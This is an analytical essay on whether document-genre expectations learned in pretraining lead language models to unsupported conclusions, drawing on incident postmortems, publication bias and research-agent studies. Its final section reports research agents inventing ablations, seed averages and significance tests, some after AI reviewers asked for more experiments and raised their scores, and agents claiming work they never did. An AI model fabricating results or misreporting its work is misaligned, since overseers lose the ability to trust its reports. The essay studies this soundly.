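# Do genre expectations learned in pretraining lead language models to unsupported conclusions?

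## What is a genre prior, and when is a conclusion unwarranted?

Language models write by continuing text, which they learn to do from an enormous number of finished documents written by people. Most kinds of document end in a set way: a research paper reports a finding, a report on a technical failure names a cause, and a short story resolves. A model that has learned these patterns might reproduce them even when its material doesn't support such an ending. Researchers have measured how often models draw unsupported conclusions, but it is harder to determine whether the kind of document causes them.

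Suppose an engineer gives a model the logs of a payment service that failed for half an hour, along with a blank template for a postmortem, the report software teams write after an outage. The logs show database calls timing out from 14:02 and traffic recovering after a restart at 14:31, but not why the calls timed out. The model fills in every heading anyway. Under "Root cause" it writes that a configuration change at 13:58 exhausted the connection pool, the limited set of connections a program keeps open to its database. Under "Lessons learned" it recommends reviewing configuration changes, setting an alert on pool usage, and rehearsing restarts. The report reads well, but the logs contain no configuration change, and an exhausted pool is only one of several possible causes of the timeouts.

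Real postmortem templates have a section for the root cause. Google's *Example Postmortem*, which describes a fictional outage of a Shakespeare search engine, has headings for root causes, trigger, action items and lessons learned. A template from the software company Atlassian starts with a summary, then covers root cause analysis, lessons and corrective actions. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) includes the root cause in its definition of a postmortem.

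Actual incident reports often leave out the cause. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, collected public reports from five cloud platforms to test models on, and found that many were brief notes that the issue was over. They excluded these because, without a stated cause, they had nothing to score. Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026), in *SLS-Bench*, built 90 test tasks from published incident reports, and the only question they ask the models in each task calls for a root cause. The convention of naming a cause is therefore stronger in the model documents, and in the tests researchers build from incident reports, than in everyday practice.

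### From text predictor to assistant

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns these probabilities by predicting how existing documents continue. Anthropic's essay *The persona selection model* gives news articles, code and forum conversations as examples of such documents. The result of pretraining is called a base model, and if it is given the first half of a postmortem, it tends to write the second half.

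Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then push it toward answers that people or other models prefer, and often reward it for answers that a program can check. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of models before and after this process, follows a small open model, OLMo 2 7B, through these steps one at a time. A model that has gone through post-training is called a tuned model, and most people use tuned models.

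Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer or conclude, or stating that the evidence is insufficient. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where a model disclaims an answer and then gives one. Measurements of abstention depend on which of these responses count. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions, does not count a response as abstention if it answers the question as written without sufficient caveats. In the payment example, an abstaining model would have written under "Root cause" that the logs were not enough to determine the cause, and perhaps that the database server's own records might be.

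### Genre, prior and closure

A genre is a recognizable kind of document with a conventional structure. The rhetoric scholar Carolyn Miller treats the structure as secondary and defines genre as a typified response to a recurrent rhetorical situation (Miller 2015, summarizing a 1984 definition). People write postmortems, for example, because outages recur and organizations want to learn from them. A language model receives only the textual traces of that situation, such as a title, headings or a tone, and these traces are the genre cues.

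A genre prior is the probability a model gives to a type of ending because of the kind of document it seems to be writing, before it weighs the particular evidence. Write C for "the document names a cause", G for the genre cues and E for the evidence, here the logs. The genre prior is P(C | G), and Bayes' rule gives the odds once the evidence comes in:

odds(C | G, E) = odds(C | G) × P(E | C, G) / P(E | not C, G)

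Suppose nine in ten postmortems name a cause, so the prior odds are 9 to 1, and logs as bare as the payment service's are three times as common in postmortems that don't name one. Given such logs, the odds fall to 3 to 1, so a perfect predictor of postmortems would still name a cause three times in four. This is correct as a forecast of what the finished document contains, because engineers often find the cause somewhere other than in the logs. But the predictor would have no evidence that the cause it named was the actual cause in this payment service.

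*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much the kind of document alone reveals about whether a case will end with a cause. In its 731 cases, mostly from official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects and from server incidents, a model requests evidence from a file and then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open. Four transport and chemical-safety boards determined a cause in 110 of 140 cases, while the US aviation reports did so in only 19 of 142. A rule that uses only the source of a case scores 83.0 on the paper's test of whether to close, where guessing scores 50. Source is only a stand-in for genre, since it also goes along with the type of accident and the amount of evidence. Still, the figures show that a prior of this sort can be highly informative and need not favor a conclusion. A model trained mostly on these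 aviation reports could reasonably be expected to predict "undetermined".

The idea that document type shapes what a model writes is familiar in work on style. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) attributes the many headers and lists in model output to users mostly eliciting formal, explanatory text, which leads the model to draw on a small part of what it learned. A genre prior would be the same kind of influence on how a document ends.

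The term "closure" comes from the study of narrative. Klauk, Köppe and Onea (2016), in *More on narrative closure*, reconstruct an account by the philosopher Noël Carroll on which a story has closure when it answers the main questions its plot has raised and the reader therefore has a "feeling of finality". A story can stop without closure. In their example, two lovers flee into the woods on a winter night. The story has closure if they fall into a frozen pond and die, but not if the text breaks off when they hear the wolves howl. Carroll allows that texts other than narratives can have closure too, and the idea extends easily to a postmortem, which raises the question of why the service broke, or a consultation, which raises the question of what ails the patient. Closure is an ending that settles the question a document has raised, by a finding, a cause, a diagnosis, a lesson or a resolution.

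Readers usually want closure, and the evidence often supports it. Closure is unwarranted when the material available to the model does not support it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) similarly distinguishes text based on supplied evidence, retrieved passages or computation from text that comes only from the model's learned distribution. Both kinds of text are useful, but it is a mistake to present the second kind as if it were the first.

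### Three conditions for blaming the genre

Unwarranted closure is a behavior, and a genre prior is one possible explanation of it. To count a case as closure caused by genre, three things must all hold:

1. The ending is of the type the genre expects.
2. The context does not support it.
3. The ending would become less likely if the genre cues changed while the evidence stayed the same.

The payment postmortem meets the first two conditions. It names a cause and draws lessons, as postmortems do, and the logs support neither. To test the third condition, someone would have to give the model the same logs without the postmortem format. If the exhausted pool appears just as often in a loose set of notes, the genre was not responsible. Another possible explanation is a general habit of guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of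 language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimize for those tests end up with models that guess. Guessing learned this way would appear in every kind of document.

Most studies test only whether a model reaches the expected ending and whether that ending lacks support. For example, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. They found that three of the ten models stated broader conclusions than the original in 26 to 73 percent of cases. This comparison cannot show whether the models overgeneralize specifically when summarizing science or tend to make sweeping statements in general.

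Bi and colleagues instead kept the source of each case fixed and removed the evidence behind its conclusion. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a frontier model, still closed 93 percent of the cases. Whether it closed a case therefore depended little on that evidence, but the result does not identify what it did depend on.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) comes closest to varying the cues alone. Usman asked thirteen models the same question about the same input and changed only the format of the answer. One input was a viral post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. When GPT-5.5 wrote freely, it reported 98 percent of the time that it had no reply data, but when the format required a field for the sentiment of the replies, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. This is strong evidence that the output format alone can produce a conclusion. However, a data field is not a genre. Even the payment example mixes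 the influences of format and genre, because a template with a "Root cause" heading is both a form and a genre cue.

### Hallucination, overconfidence and obedience

Three better-known failings overlap with unwarranted closure, and the payment postmortem shows all of them at once.

Factual hallucination is the production of false statements of any kind. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and note that another common definition is text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. The configuration change at 13:58 is extrinsic. If the model presents it as a log entry, it is also what *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models fail at root cause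 analysis, calls fabricated evidence, meaning a specific alert, metric, log or trace that a reader cannot find in the record. A reader can check for fabricated evidence by searching the record, but checking a conclusion requires judging what the whole record supports.

A conclusion can also be true and still unwarranted. In Google's example, an engineer finds the decisive clue in the logs at 15:18 and confirms against the code that the search program was leaking file descriptors, the handles it needs for open files and connections. If the record ended at 15:17, a model that named the leak would be right by luck. The diagnosis of an exhausted connection pool may also be right by luck.

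Overconfidence is too much certainty in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The postmortem states as fact that the pool ran out, but the timeouts only justified saying that it possibly did. Bi and colleagues scored overconfidence separately from error. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84 percent of their test cases, yet 91 percent of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. The 91 percent figure depends heavily on the judge, which was itself a language model. With a different model as judge, it was 55 percent.

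A model can also close a case even when it words its conclusion carefully. In one case, a small aircraft hit trees on takeoff after partially losing engine power, and the official investigation could not determine why the power was lost. Gemini wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but still marked the case closed. A model may also be far too sure of a detail in the middle of a document that rightly ends with an open question.

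Obedience means that the model supplied a conclusion because the user asked for one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) describes a stark case. "Premature closure" is a medical term for committing to a diagnosis or plan too soon. The prompt described a five-year-old with signs that pointed strongly to appendicitis, and told the model to write emergency department discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge, in some responses while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. The instruction is enough to explain this result, even though a discharge note is a genre that presupposes the patient goes home.

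Obedience is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a genre prior, because a template is both a cue and a request. An engineer who supplies a "Root cause" heading has in effect asked for a root cause. But a request can leave room for uncertainty. Iakovlev and colleagues ask every model for the evidence and a level of confidence along with the cause, so a model can comply and still report that it has little evidence.

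### Why fiction needs its own standard

The requirement that the context fail to support the ending cannot be applied to stories, so "unwarranted" has no meaning for them. A reader can check a postmortem against the payment service's logs, which exist apart from it, but no such record exists for the lovers in the woods. The author decides whether they die in the pond or reach the next village, and neither ending is false or goes beyond the evidence. We can only compare whether models' stories resolve more often, earlier or more completely than the stories people write.

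How language models compare with human writers will depend on which writers. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly predict each story's ending as the text unfolded, and recorded how often the predictions failed. In the last fifth of the text, 61 percent failed for stories from *The New Yorker* and 22 percent for stories by leading language models. The figures for two collections of amateur fiction were 31 and 38 percent, so the models were much closer to the amateurs than to the professionals. The measure also reflects how early a story gives away its ending, which is related to closure but not the same, since a reader can foresee an unresolved ending. Some human stories depend on withholding an answer. Klauk and colleagues cite a very short piece by Kafka in which a man late for his train asks a policeman the way. The policeman laughs and tells him to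 give it up, and the reader never learns whether the man reaches the station.

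## How could training on finished documents teach a model to conclude?

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token without any label for the kind of document it comes from. But the kind of document strongly affects which token is likely to come next. The word "root" tends to come before "cause" in a postmortem and before "rot" in a gardening manual. A model that can infer the kind of document from its first lines will predict the rest better, including the ending, so training strengthens whatever internal computation makes that inference.

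If a model does this well, the probability it gives to an ending is a weighted average over the genres the text might belong to:

p(ending | context) = Σ_g p(g | context) × p(ending | g, context)

The context is everything before the ending, including the title, headings, logs and any instructions. The symbol Σ_g means a sum over all genres g. The first term, p(g | context), is the probability that a text with this context belongs to genre g. These probabilities add up to one and weight the second term, p(ending | g, context), which is the probability that a document of genre g with this context ends in the given way. The evidence mainly affects the second term, and the genre prior is what that term would be if the context held only the genre cues.

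Some invented numbers for the payment service show how the terms interact. Suppose the logs and a bare title leave a 50 percent chance that the text is a postmortem, 30 percent that it is a short status notice and 20 percent that it is a chat between engineers. With logs like these, postmortems name a cause 90 percent of the time, notices 10 percent and chats 30 percent. The probability of a named cause is then 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.06, or 54 percent. Now suppose the engineer adds blank headings for the root cause and lessons learned, and the chances become 96 percent for a postmortem, 1 percent for a notice and 3 percent for a chat. The probability of a named cause rises to 87 percent, although the headings contain no information about the outage.

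The formula adapts a theory of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model, gives the highest probability to "Polish". They explain that Wikipedia biographies typically go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model trained on them has learned to infer a hidden "concept" that the sentences of a document share. In their mathematical setting, each training document has a randomly drawn concept, which determines how likely each token is to follow the others. A perfect predictor of such documents averages its predictions over the concepts, weighting each concept by its probability given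 the prompt. Replacing "concept" with "genre" gives the formula above.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the average converges to a single concept if the signal in the prompt's examples exceeds the error that arises because a prompt looks different from a training document. The weight of every wrong concept then shrinks exponentially as examples are added. By analogy, a title, a timeline and a set of headings that all point to a postmortem should quickly leave only that genre in the sum.

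The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly, and the accompanying experiments use small models and synthetic text. The theory therefore shows that learning to predict coherent documents is enough, in principle, to produce this behavior, but not that a large commercial model produces its endings this way.

### Which cases become documents

A model learns the second term from documents, and people do not write about a random sample of cases. An engineer who finds a memory leak has something to write up, while one who restarts the server and never learns what was wrong may just close the ticket. These documents therefore overrepresent solved cases, even if each one is accurate.

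Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents, of which 400 have a known cause. Its engineers write postmortems for 360 of those 400 and for 30 of the other 600. Of these 390 postmortems, 92 percent name a cause, while only 40 percent of all incidents have a known cause.

Suppose the logging system also failed in 5 percent of the solved incidents and 50 percent of the unsolved ones, leaving a gap in the logs. A gap is then evidence that nobody found the cause, because it is ten times as likely in unsolved incidents. Suppose also that the gap itself doesn't affect whether anyone writes a postmortem.

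| | Cause known | Cause unknown | Share with a known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Incidents with a postmortem | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| All incidents with a gap in the logs | 20 | 300 | 6% |
| Postmortems on incidents with a gap in the logs | 18 | 15 | 55% |

The gap divides the odds of a known cause by ten in both populations. Among postmortems, those odds start at 12 to 1 and fall to 1.2 to 1, while among all incidents they start at 2 to 3 and fall to 1 to 15. A model trained on the postmortems that gives a 55 percent chance of a named cause is right about postmortems. But the same 55 percent is far too high when an engineer pastes in the logs of a fresh outage, gap included, and asks for a postmortem, because a fresh outage comes from the full 1,000 incidents.

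The error comes from a change in the order of events. In the company's archive, somebody had usually found the cause before the document was written, so the word "postmortem" at the top of a page was good evidence that somebody knew the answer. When a user asks a model for a postmortem, the document comes first, and the word is no longer evidence that anybody knows the cause. A model that has learned only how documents continue has no particular reason to treat the two situations differently.

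### How strong selection is in science

Nobody has counted unwritten postmortems, but researchers have measured the same kind of selection in science for decades. The most direct evidence comes from a program that runs survey experiments for American social scientists and records all of them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 of these studies. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up, so much of the selection happened before a journal editor was involved. This selection may be weakening. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, found that scholars in later projects from the same program still left insignificant results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous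 decade.

In a registered report, the journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers in psychology. The hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the standard papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Some of this gap could exist because researchers choose registered reports for different hypotheses, for example when they want to repeat a doubtful experiment. But direct replications explain little of it, since excluding them raises the figure for registered reports only to 50 percent, according to the paper's preprint.

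The largest count is from political science. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 39,820 articles that use statistics. Ninety-four percent of the abstracts report at least one positive finding, and only 1.7 percent report null results alone. The share reporting only null results was almost the same in 2010–2014 as in 2020–2024. Among articles with preregistered plans, that share was 6.3 percent.

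To judge how odd this is, Briggs and colleagues estimate how many null results the field should produce. They take the average test in political science to have a 25 percent chance of detecting a real effect, assume generously that three quarters of the hypotheses are true, and allow the usual 5 percent rate of false positives. The share of tests that come out null is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

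If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80 percent chance of a null result, all five will be null about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For the calculation to match the published record, such a study must have only about a 4 percent chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. That number depends on the assumptions, but it stayed below 10 percent under every reasonable combination tested. The calculation does not separate authors who give up on a study from editors who reject it, but the difference hardly matters for a model trained on the published record.

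Even when null results are published, the reports often end on a positive note. Researchers call it spin when a report highlights a treatment's benefit although the main result was not statistically significant, or draws attention away from that result. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) examined 72 such trials published in December 2006. Spin was most common in the conclusions, the part that states what the study found. In the abstracts, it appeared in 38 percent of results sections and 58 percent of conclusions sections. In the main text, it rose from 29 percent in the results to 43 percent in the discussion and 50 percent in the conclusions.

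Later reviews in other fields suggest that this was not limited to 2006. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reports spin in 57 percent of the abstracts for 93 heart trials with nonsignificant main results. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 31 of 59 articles on trials from 2019 and 2020, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports it in 40 of 51 abstracts.

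When null studies go unwritten, positive endings become more common across the genre, and a model would learn to expect them. Spin would instead teach it what tends to follow a null result, so a model that predicts trial reports well should sometimes spin null results too. This is separate from how it summarizes existing abstracts.

### Do models inherit the skew?

Training on a skewed literature could plausibly skew a model, but the papers that argue this have not tested it. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that a model trained mostly on positive results learns that most experiments succeed. The paper proposes, but does not run, an experiment in which researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show models only what was known at the start of each, ask for the probability of success, and compare the answers with the outcomes. Lee expects the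 models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

Such a result would leave other explanations open, since a model could be optimistic about medicine for reasons unrelated to publishing. Lee's second proposal, to test whether the models' errors are largest in the medical fields with the strongest publication bias, is more informative. If they were, the literature would be a much more likely cause. Even then, the test would concern forecasts of trials rather than the endings of documents.

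Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure the skew with a "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts the 36 percent of studies that succeeded in a large replication project from the 92 percent presented as successful, which gives a gap of 0.56. The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35.

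Chauhan then argues that automated research systems widen the gap because each of their three stages (retrieving papers, writing a synthesis and scoring the output) favors positive claims. The paper gives the stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a product of 2.18. Chauhan chose these multipliers rather than measuring them, guided by loosely related findings such as the 40-point publication advantage in the survey experiments. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product could never have shown that a system narrows the gap.

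Chauhan's example of ego depletion is more useful than the index. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many experiments supported it before a large replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it. A system that retrieves only the earlier papers could propose new treatments based on ego depletion and cite real studies for every claim, without any component making anything up. Chauhan therefore places the gap in the publication system rather than in the language model.

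### Evidence should outweigh the genre

The main objection to this account is that a good predictor uses the evidence as well as the genre. A model that ignored a null result in the middle of a paper would predict the rest badly, and pretraining would correct this. Training data also contains many null results. Abstracts rarely report a null result as their only finding, but Briggs and colleagues found that 18 percent of abstracts mention at least one, and the tables inside papers contain many more.

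The arithmetic supports the objection. If the genre prior is the 96 percent of standard psychology papers with a positive first result, the odds of a positive conclusion start at 24 to 1. If a plain statement that the predicted effect did not appear is 500 times as common in papers that conclude against their hypothesis as in papers that conclude in favor of it, that statement lowers the odds to 24 to 500, a probability of less than 5 percent. The figure of 500 is invented, but a large number is reasonable for such a direct statement. A clearly reported null result should therefore outweigh even a very strong prior.

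The same arithmetic shows when the prior should outweigh the evidence. Let R be how many times more likely the evidence is to appear in documents that reach no conclusion than in documents that reach one. The evidence divides the prior odds of a conclusion by R, so a conclusion remains more likely than not as long as R is smaller than those prior odds. This result is derived from Bayes' rule and is not an experimental finding.

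The prior should matter most when the evidence is weak, because R is then close to 1. For example, database timeouts occur both in outages that engineers explain and in outages they never explain, so observing timeouts hardly changes the odds.

Missing evidence should have a similar effect. Engineers often find the cause outside the logs they quote, so in the training text, the lines above the "Root cause" heading will often fail to establish the cause stated below it. From such examples, a model can learn to state a firm conclusion even when the page contains too little evidence for it. The engineers had other evidence for their conclusions, but a model given only the pasted logs has none.

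Evidence unlike anything in training is harder to reason about. For example, the model has had no chance to learn R for the error codes of a private system, though the headings around them are familiar. If it treats the codes as uninformative, it falls back on the prior. But it could just as well misread them in either direction. The theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training.

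Spin is an exception to the objection. In the trials that Boutron and colleagues studied, the authors had the nonsignificant result, but most of the abstracts still ended with spin. If R describes how documents end rather than what is true, it will be too small in any genre whose authors habitually describe null results too favorably. A model that predicted those documents better would reproduce the habit more faithfully.

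This derivation can be tested by changing the genre cues, which should affect the conclusion a lot when the evidence is thin and hardly at all when it is decisive. A general habit of guessing would not make the conclusion depend on those cues.

### Prompts that draw on a narrow slice of the training data

Users mostly ask models for explanatory text, so their prompts are not a random sample of the training data, and model output amplifies the habits of explanatory writing. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* makes this argument about headers and lists, but it applies to endings too. In the formula, typical prompts put most of the weight p(g | context) on a few expository genres. If writing in those genres reaches conclusions more readily than text in general, the model will too.

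The paper adds that a header or a numbered list makes the following text more predictable and tends to lead to more headers and lists. It seems reasonable to extend this to endings, since after a model writes the heading "Conclusion", a conclusion is the most likely text to come next.

To measure the effect, the paper counts 24 features of style in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models, most of them small or now old, and compares the rates with those in samples of 100,000 documents from public training collections. On average, the models use "in conclusion" at about 50 times the baseline rate, bullet points at about 31 times and headers at about 169 times. They also hedge slightly less than the training text, using words such as "might", "perhaps" and "possibly" at 83 percent of the baseline rate.

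The figure of 50 times is less dramatic than it looks, because "in conclusion" is rare to begin with. It accounts for about 14 of every million tokens in the Pile, one of the two collections. Fifty times that is roughly once in 1,400 tokens, or less than once per text, since the texts stopped at 1,024 tokens. The phrase also doesn't imply a definite conclusion, since an essay can close with "in conclusion, the evidence is mixed".

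A larger problem is that all 15 prompts ask for expository essays, on subjects such as remote work, climate change and the regulation of cryptocurrency. The paper then compares these essays with a baseline made up of every kind of document. The ratio it reports is a product of two others:

(model essays / all documents) = (human essays / all documents) × (model essays / human essays)

The first factor on the right is the context shift, which would affect a human essayist just as much. The second is any excess due to the model itself. Measuring them separately would require human essays on the same subjects, and the paper has none. People who write essays about remote work may also use "in conclusion" dozens of times as often as it appears in the average document. Because of how its prompts were chosen, the paper also cannot show how often real users ask for this kind of text. It acknowledges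 that its proposed mechanism is not causally verified.

The paper also compares four base models with their tuned versions, finds no statistically significant difference (p-values from 0.26 to 0.89), and concludes that post-training is not the cause of the style. That conclusion is too strong, because the average ratio rose in three of the four pairs. In the smallest model, OLMo 1B, it rose from 8 to 105 times the baseline, and the test was too weak for even that increase to be significant.

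## Do research agents report findings that their experiments did not produce?

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to run experiments or analyses and writes them up. Researchers who compared agents' papers with the code and logs behind them have often found claims that the work does not support. It is less clear whether the conventions of the research paper cause these unsupported claims.

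The conventions of machine-learning papers leave room for an agent to report findings that its experiments did not produce. A paper usually has a main result, in which a new method beats an older one (the baseline). It also tends to have an ablation study, which removes or changes one component at a time to see which ones matter, and an analysis of why the method works. Human authors who lack an ablation study will normally run one before they submit, so published papers rarely have an ablation heading without results below it. An agent, however, can get to that section of its paper without having any ablation results to report.

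### From experiments to a manuscript

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works roughly like a new research student. A human supplies a published paper with its source files and code. A language model lists the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement and searches the literature for similar ideas. A coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4) writes a working implementation of the idea, makes up to 50 attempts to modify it so that it beats the baseline, and then runs ablations.

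The system runs ablations only after a method has beaten the baseline, so every paper starts from a positive main result. Miyai and colleagues tried about ten ideas for each baseline paper and found one that worked. The system has no step for writing up the ideas that failed, so its papers go through the same kind of selection that makes the human literature so positive.

Claude Code also writes the paper. It receives a conference template, the code, structured summaries of the results, ablation tables that a program has already typeset, and a file of instructions on what belongs in each section. It drafts the method section first, then an outline, then the whole paper. It revises the draft over three rounds in response to feedback, some of it from AI reviewers that fill in a conference review form. Finally, it cuts the paper to eight pages.

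The instructions repeatedly prohibit making up results. The file requires the agent to report results accurately "even if they are negative or inconclusive" and to include only those that appear in the logs. The revision prompt also forbids, in capitals, inventing data when a reviewer asks for an experiment the agent doesn't have.

### Experiments that nobody ran

The system produced 18 papers, six for each of three baselines. For each baseline, one of the human authors picked the paper that looked best, and the team checked these three against the code and the results. None of them cited a nonexistent work or used test data improperly. But the team found several descriptions of auxiliary experiments that the system had never run.

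The clearest case is a paper on detecting images from categories that a classifier was not trained on. According to an appendix section headed "Statistical Significance", all results are averages over three runs with different random seeds, the improvements are significant on all four test datasets by paired t-tests, and the gain on one dataset has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 3.1 percent. The system had run the experiment only once, so it had nothing to average and no basis for a t-test. The paper also mentions an experiment with a second scoring method, which the system never ran.

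Another paper, on detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data, reports in its ablation section that the new method beats the baseline at every value of one setting. The system had varied that setting only for the new method, so it had no baseline results to support the comparison.

Miyai and colleagues observe that such inventions often appear in ablation or analysis passages rather than in the main results, where a reader would easily notice them. They don't give counts, and their own examples are more scattered than this suggests. The experiment with the second scoring method is in the method section, and the significance tests are in an appendix. The inventions seem to have been in supporting material, but the evidence for anything more precise is only a handful of cases.

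The writing agent's behavior during development is more informative. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, the agent often made some up for the next version, and the paper's review score rose. Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies, the explicit prohibition and the structured summaries of real results. The summaries were particularly important because, even with the prohibition, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough real ones. The three papers they checked came from the system with both remedies.

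### What explains the location?

A genre account would predict invention in supporting passages. The model has a table of real numbers for the main result, but under a heading with no data it falls back on the genre prior, which favors results that support the method. The invented significance tests meet the first two conditions for closure caused by genre, because a paper is expected to contain such tests and the context does not support them. The benefit of supplying real results also fits this account.

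A general habit of guessing would also produce this pattern, because a model that fills any gap with something plausible will invent most where it has least to copy. Miyai and colleagues always asked for a conference paper, so their results cannot show whether the agent would have invented less in a laboratory log or a short memo based on the same data.

The agent was also under direct pressure. When a reviewer calls the ablations insufficient, a model that adds more may simply be obeying. The conference reviews that Miyai and colleagues reprint show that such requests are ordinary. Reviewers of an earlier version of the image paper objected that it had no error bars and reported single runs, a gap that the invented statistics in the later version would fill. There is no sign that the writing agent saw those reviews, but its own AI reviewers could easily have made the same complaint.

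The system's prompts also encourage overstatement, although they ban invention. The instruction file describes the agent as "an ambitious AI researcher" who wants to publish. It calls for an intuitive explanation of why the method works well and forbids a limitations section. The feedback prompt advises against flagging claims as overstated and calls for ways to make them more compelling instead. If a reviewer requests a missing experiment, the agent is told to first try presenting its absence as a strength or a deliberate choice, and to admit that the experiment is out of scope only as a last resort. These instructions could explain much of the overstatement even if pretraining played no part.

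The AI reviewers rewarded papers for looking complete. DeepReviewer, a model trained to grade papers, gave the selected image paper a 6 out of 10. Other drafts on the same baseline received 6.25 and 6.5, but Miyai and colleagues found more invented numbers and claims in them than in the selected paper. A developer who optimized the system for review scores would therefore risk selecting papers with more invented content.

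### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

In a different kind of error, the image paper attributes a measured result to an experiment that the system never ran. Its ablation table reports 92.1 percent for a version without "adaptive scheduling", a technique that changes the weights of the training objectives over time. That result came from a version that reversed the schedule.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection of agents' papers for examining how common this is. The researchers asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would have to establish. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these problems and submitted a paper with code and logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with the files, using integrity questions specific to the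 problem.

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match its code in 90 of them, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done in 68. A submission fails if it misses even one question, but Lee and colleagues report that 104 would still fail if passing required only 90 percent of the questions.

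The choice of judge matters more. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the same submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. But when the agents were grouped by developer, both judges ranked the groups in the same order.

Most of these failures concern the work itself rather than the conclusions the agent drew from it. Lee and colleagues put only 21 submissions in the category of misleading comparisons or conclusions. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, typical entries from the judge are a paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs record 320, or ten seeds when the agent ran nine. A paper's conclusion can be sound despite such errors.

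False claims of completed work also vary widely between agents, appearing in one of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions and in 12 of Kimi K3's. All nine models presumably learned from much the same scientific literature, so an expectation learned there cannot explain the difference by itself. Later training, general ability and the software around each model are all plausible reasons. A genre prior could still contribute, but if so, some agents are much better at overriding it.

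To separate invented numbers from misplaced ones, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. For each number, the annotators saw the surrounding sentence or table cell and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files. Forty-five numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right result. They found 47 only under a different experiment, metric or run, and did not find the other 6. After adjustment for sampling, 81 percent of the unsupported numbers were in the files but misplaced. In one case, the fidelity of 0.9992 reported for a paper's new method was the baseline's score. In another, a standard deviation was reported as an average error.

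Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution rather than invention. But their calibration data make chance matches a serious concern.

To test their matching software, they changed each number by seven units in its last decimal place, so that it was certain to be wrong, and searched the same files for the altered number. They found a match 88 percent of the time because the files contain so many numbers. An invented number would therefore usually appear somewhere in the files, and the annotators would label it as misplaced. The observed share of misplaced numbers, 47 of 53 or 89 percent, is about what chance alone could produce.

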